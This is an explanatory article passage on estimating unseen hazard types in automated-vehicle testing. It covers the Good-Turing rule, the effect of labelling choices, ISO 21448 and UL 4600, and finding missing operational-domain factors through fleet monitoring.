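The reason is that each event can be used to test the others. If the engineers remove one event from the records, its cause will be missing from the remaining 1,999 only if that cause occurred exactly once. Of the 2,000 events, 40 have such a cause, so the chance that the next event has a cause not yet in the records should be about 2%.

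The estimate can be imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n, where n is the number of events. With 2,000 events, the typical error could be as large as 1.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 2% estimate. With 200,000, it would be at most about 0.17 points.

The rule is most useful for deciding whether fixing each problem as it appears will make a system safe. Koopman (2018) imagined two cars that are each tested for a billion miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. One can encounter 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, all equally likely. The first two rows of the table are his assumptions, and the rest follow from them if surprises are independent.

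| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | practically 0% | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The two cars fail at the same rate during testing and can be told apart only by the number of kinds of surprise seen once. For the car with 100,000 kinds, fixing nearly 1,000 problems improves safety by 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if real surprises resemble this case, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not be enough to make automated vehicles safe.

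### Only what the labels distinguish

The Good–Turing rule counts types, so the result depends on how people label the observations. If engineers label everyone on the road "pedestrian", the first person in reflective clothing doesn't count as a new type. The rule estimates how many more types exist among those the labels can distinguish, and it can't detect a factor that the labels don't include.

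Merging labels can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. If two causes have occurred once each, merging them gives one cause that has occurred twice, and f₁ falls by two. In the fleet example, engineers who filed all 40 rare causes under "other" would reduce the estimate from 2% to zero. If they instead gave every event its own label, the estimate would be 100%. A useful set of labels distinguishes events only where the difference might affect the system.

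*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from types with no observations to all types with too few. Its measure is the total probability of types that have occurred fewer than a chosen number of times. Pal et al. point out that merging types gives only a lower bound on this probability. In one dataset from wearable motion sensors, the measure rose when they divided the same data into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and movement intensity instead of 14 activities.

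The paper's main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in types with fewer than five observations, both for finely divided motion data and for 275 hospital admissions. This figure comes from raw frequencies, which leave out unseen types, so it is not the Good–Turing estimate that the abstract describes. The close agreement between the two datasets also depends on how finely each was divided, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that other fields should expect similar figures.

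Driving data also seldom meet the rule's requirement of independent draws from operation. The 1,593 stoppages during one power cut are closer to one event than to 1,593. An estimate from Phoenix may be far too low for a fleet about to move to Boston.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. For example, a car might fail to brake because its software doesn't recognise reflective strips. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, the standard covers incomplete specifications as well as technical limits such as a sensor's range. A specific circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour is called a "triggering condition".

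The standard separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and works by reducing the unknown ones until no unreasonable risk remains. Weissensteiner and Stettinger conclude that developers should generate test scenarios that uncover as many unknown hazardous scenarios as possible.

ODD coverage measures only part of the search for unknown hazards. The grid shows the developer which cells are empty and may contain an unknown hazard, but it does not show where to look when the triggering condition is an unlisted factor. A developer could fill every cell and still not know how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

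Koopman and Widen object that the standard relies on developers identifying enough hazards before release. This may be impossible if many hazards each occur very rarely, as in the example with 100,000 kinds of surprise. The standard allows for improvements after release, but it still presumes that the risk is acceptable from the start. They think another standard, UL 4600, handles this uncertainty better because it requires developers to track safety indicators in operation and use what they learn to improve the design.

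They also propose to stop defining a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) in terms of a given environment. Developers would then have to show that the car responds acceptably to conditions outside its ODD, including ones nobody described. The coverage figure would still omit unlisted factors, but developers could not treat them as outside the scope of safety.

### Extending the list in operation

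A car's target operational domain, the conditions it meets in use, can differ from its ODD. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how much of this domain an ODD covers. In the meantime, monitoring cars in service is the most direct way to find missing factors. The European safety framework in the 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues includes such monitoring as a separate stage.

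Mixed results within a cell can be a sign of a missing factor. Suppose a fleet logs 200 emergency stops in a single cell, and the cars brake too late in eight of them. The bins may be too wide, the system may behave randomly, or the list may lack a factor. The developer can begin by recreating the eight events as exactly as possible. If the failures recur, chance is an unlikely explanation. If they recur at other speeds and rain intensities within the cell but disappear when the pedestrian changes clothes, clothing belongs on the list.

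*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a search of this kind in simulation. In 25 baseline runs, the researchers kept the weather constant but varied the pedestrian, clothing, crossing direction and location, and the system detected pedestrians inconsistently. They then tested factors separately. To test size, for instance, they compared adults with children while holding weather, walking speed, location and clothing constant. The failures fell into three groups: children, pedestrians who stood out poorly from the background, and fog. The researchers concluded that the ODD had not specified visibility well enough. The method found these factors because the researchers had thought to vary them and the simulator could do so.

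Waymo also responded to the power cut by, in effect, extending a list. The company said it was giving its cars information about regional outages, so that a car at a dark traffic light can account for whether the whole district has lost power. To test this properly, developers would need to vary the size of the outage and the number of cars requesting help.

Monitoring works only if failures are recorded. Requests for remote help are a good source of new factors, but a car sends one only when it detects that it is in difficulty. Koopman notes that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations that are rare in their training data. A car that misclassifies a worker in yellow as a road sign won't send a request. Developers therefore also need outside reports, such as crash records and complaints from emergency services, and a quick way to receive them. During the San Francisco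 outage, the city made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

When a developer adds a factor to the list, earlier coverage figures are no longer comparable with new ones. For example, if coverage was 90% and all the tests used one kind of clothing, adding clothing as a factor with four kinds reduces the figure for those tests to 22.5%. Further testing might raise it to 60%, but anyone who compared that with the original 90% would think testing had become less thorough. Developers should therefore recalculate old figures whenever the list changes.
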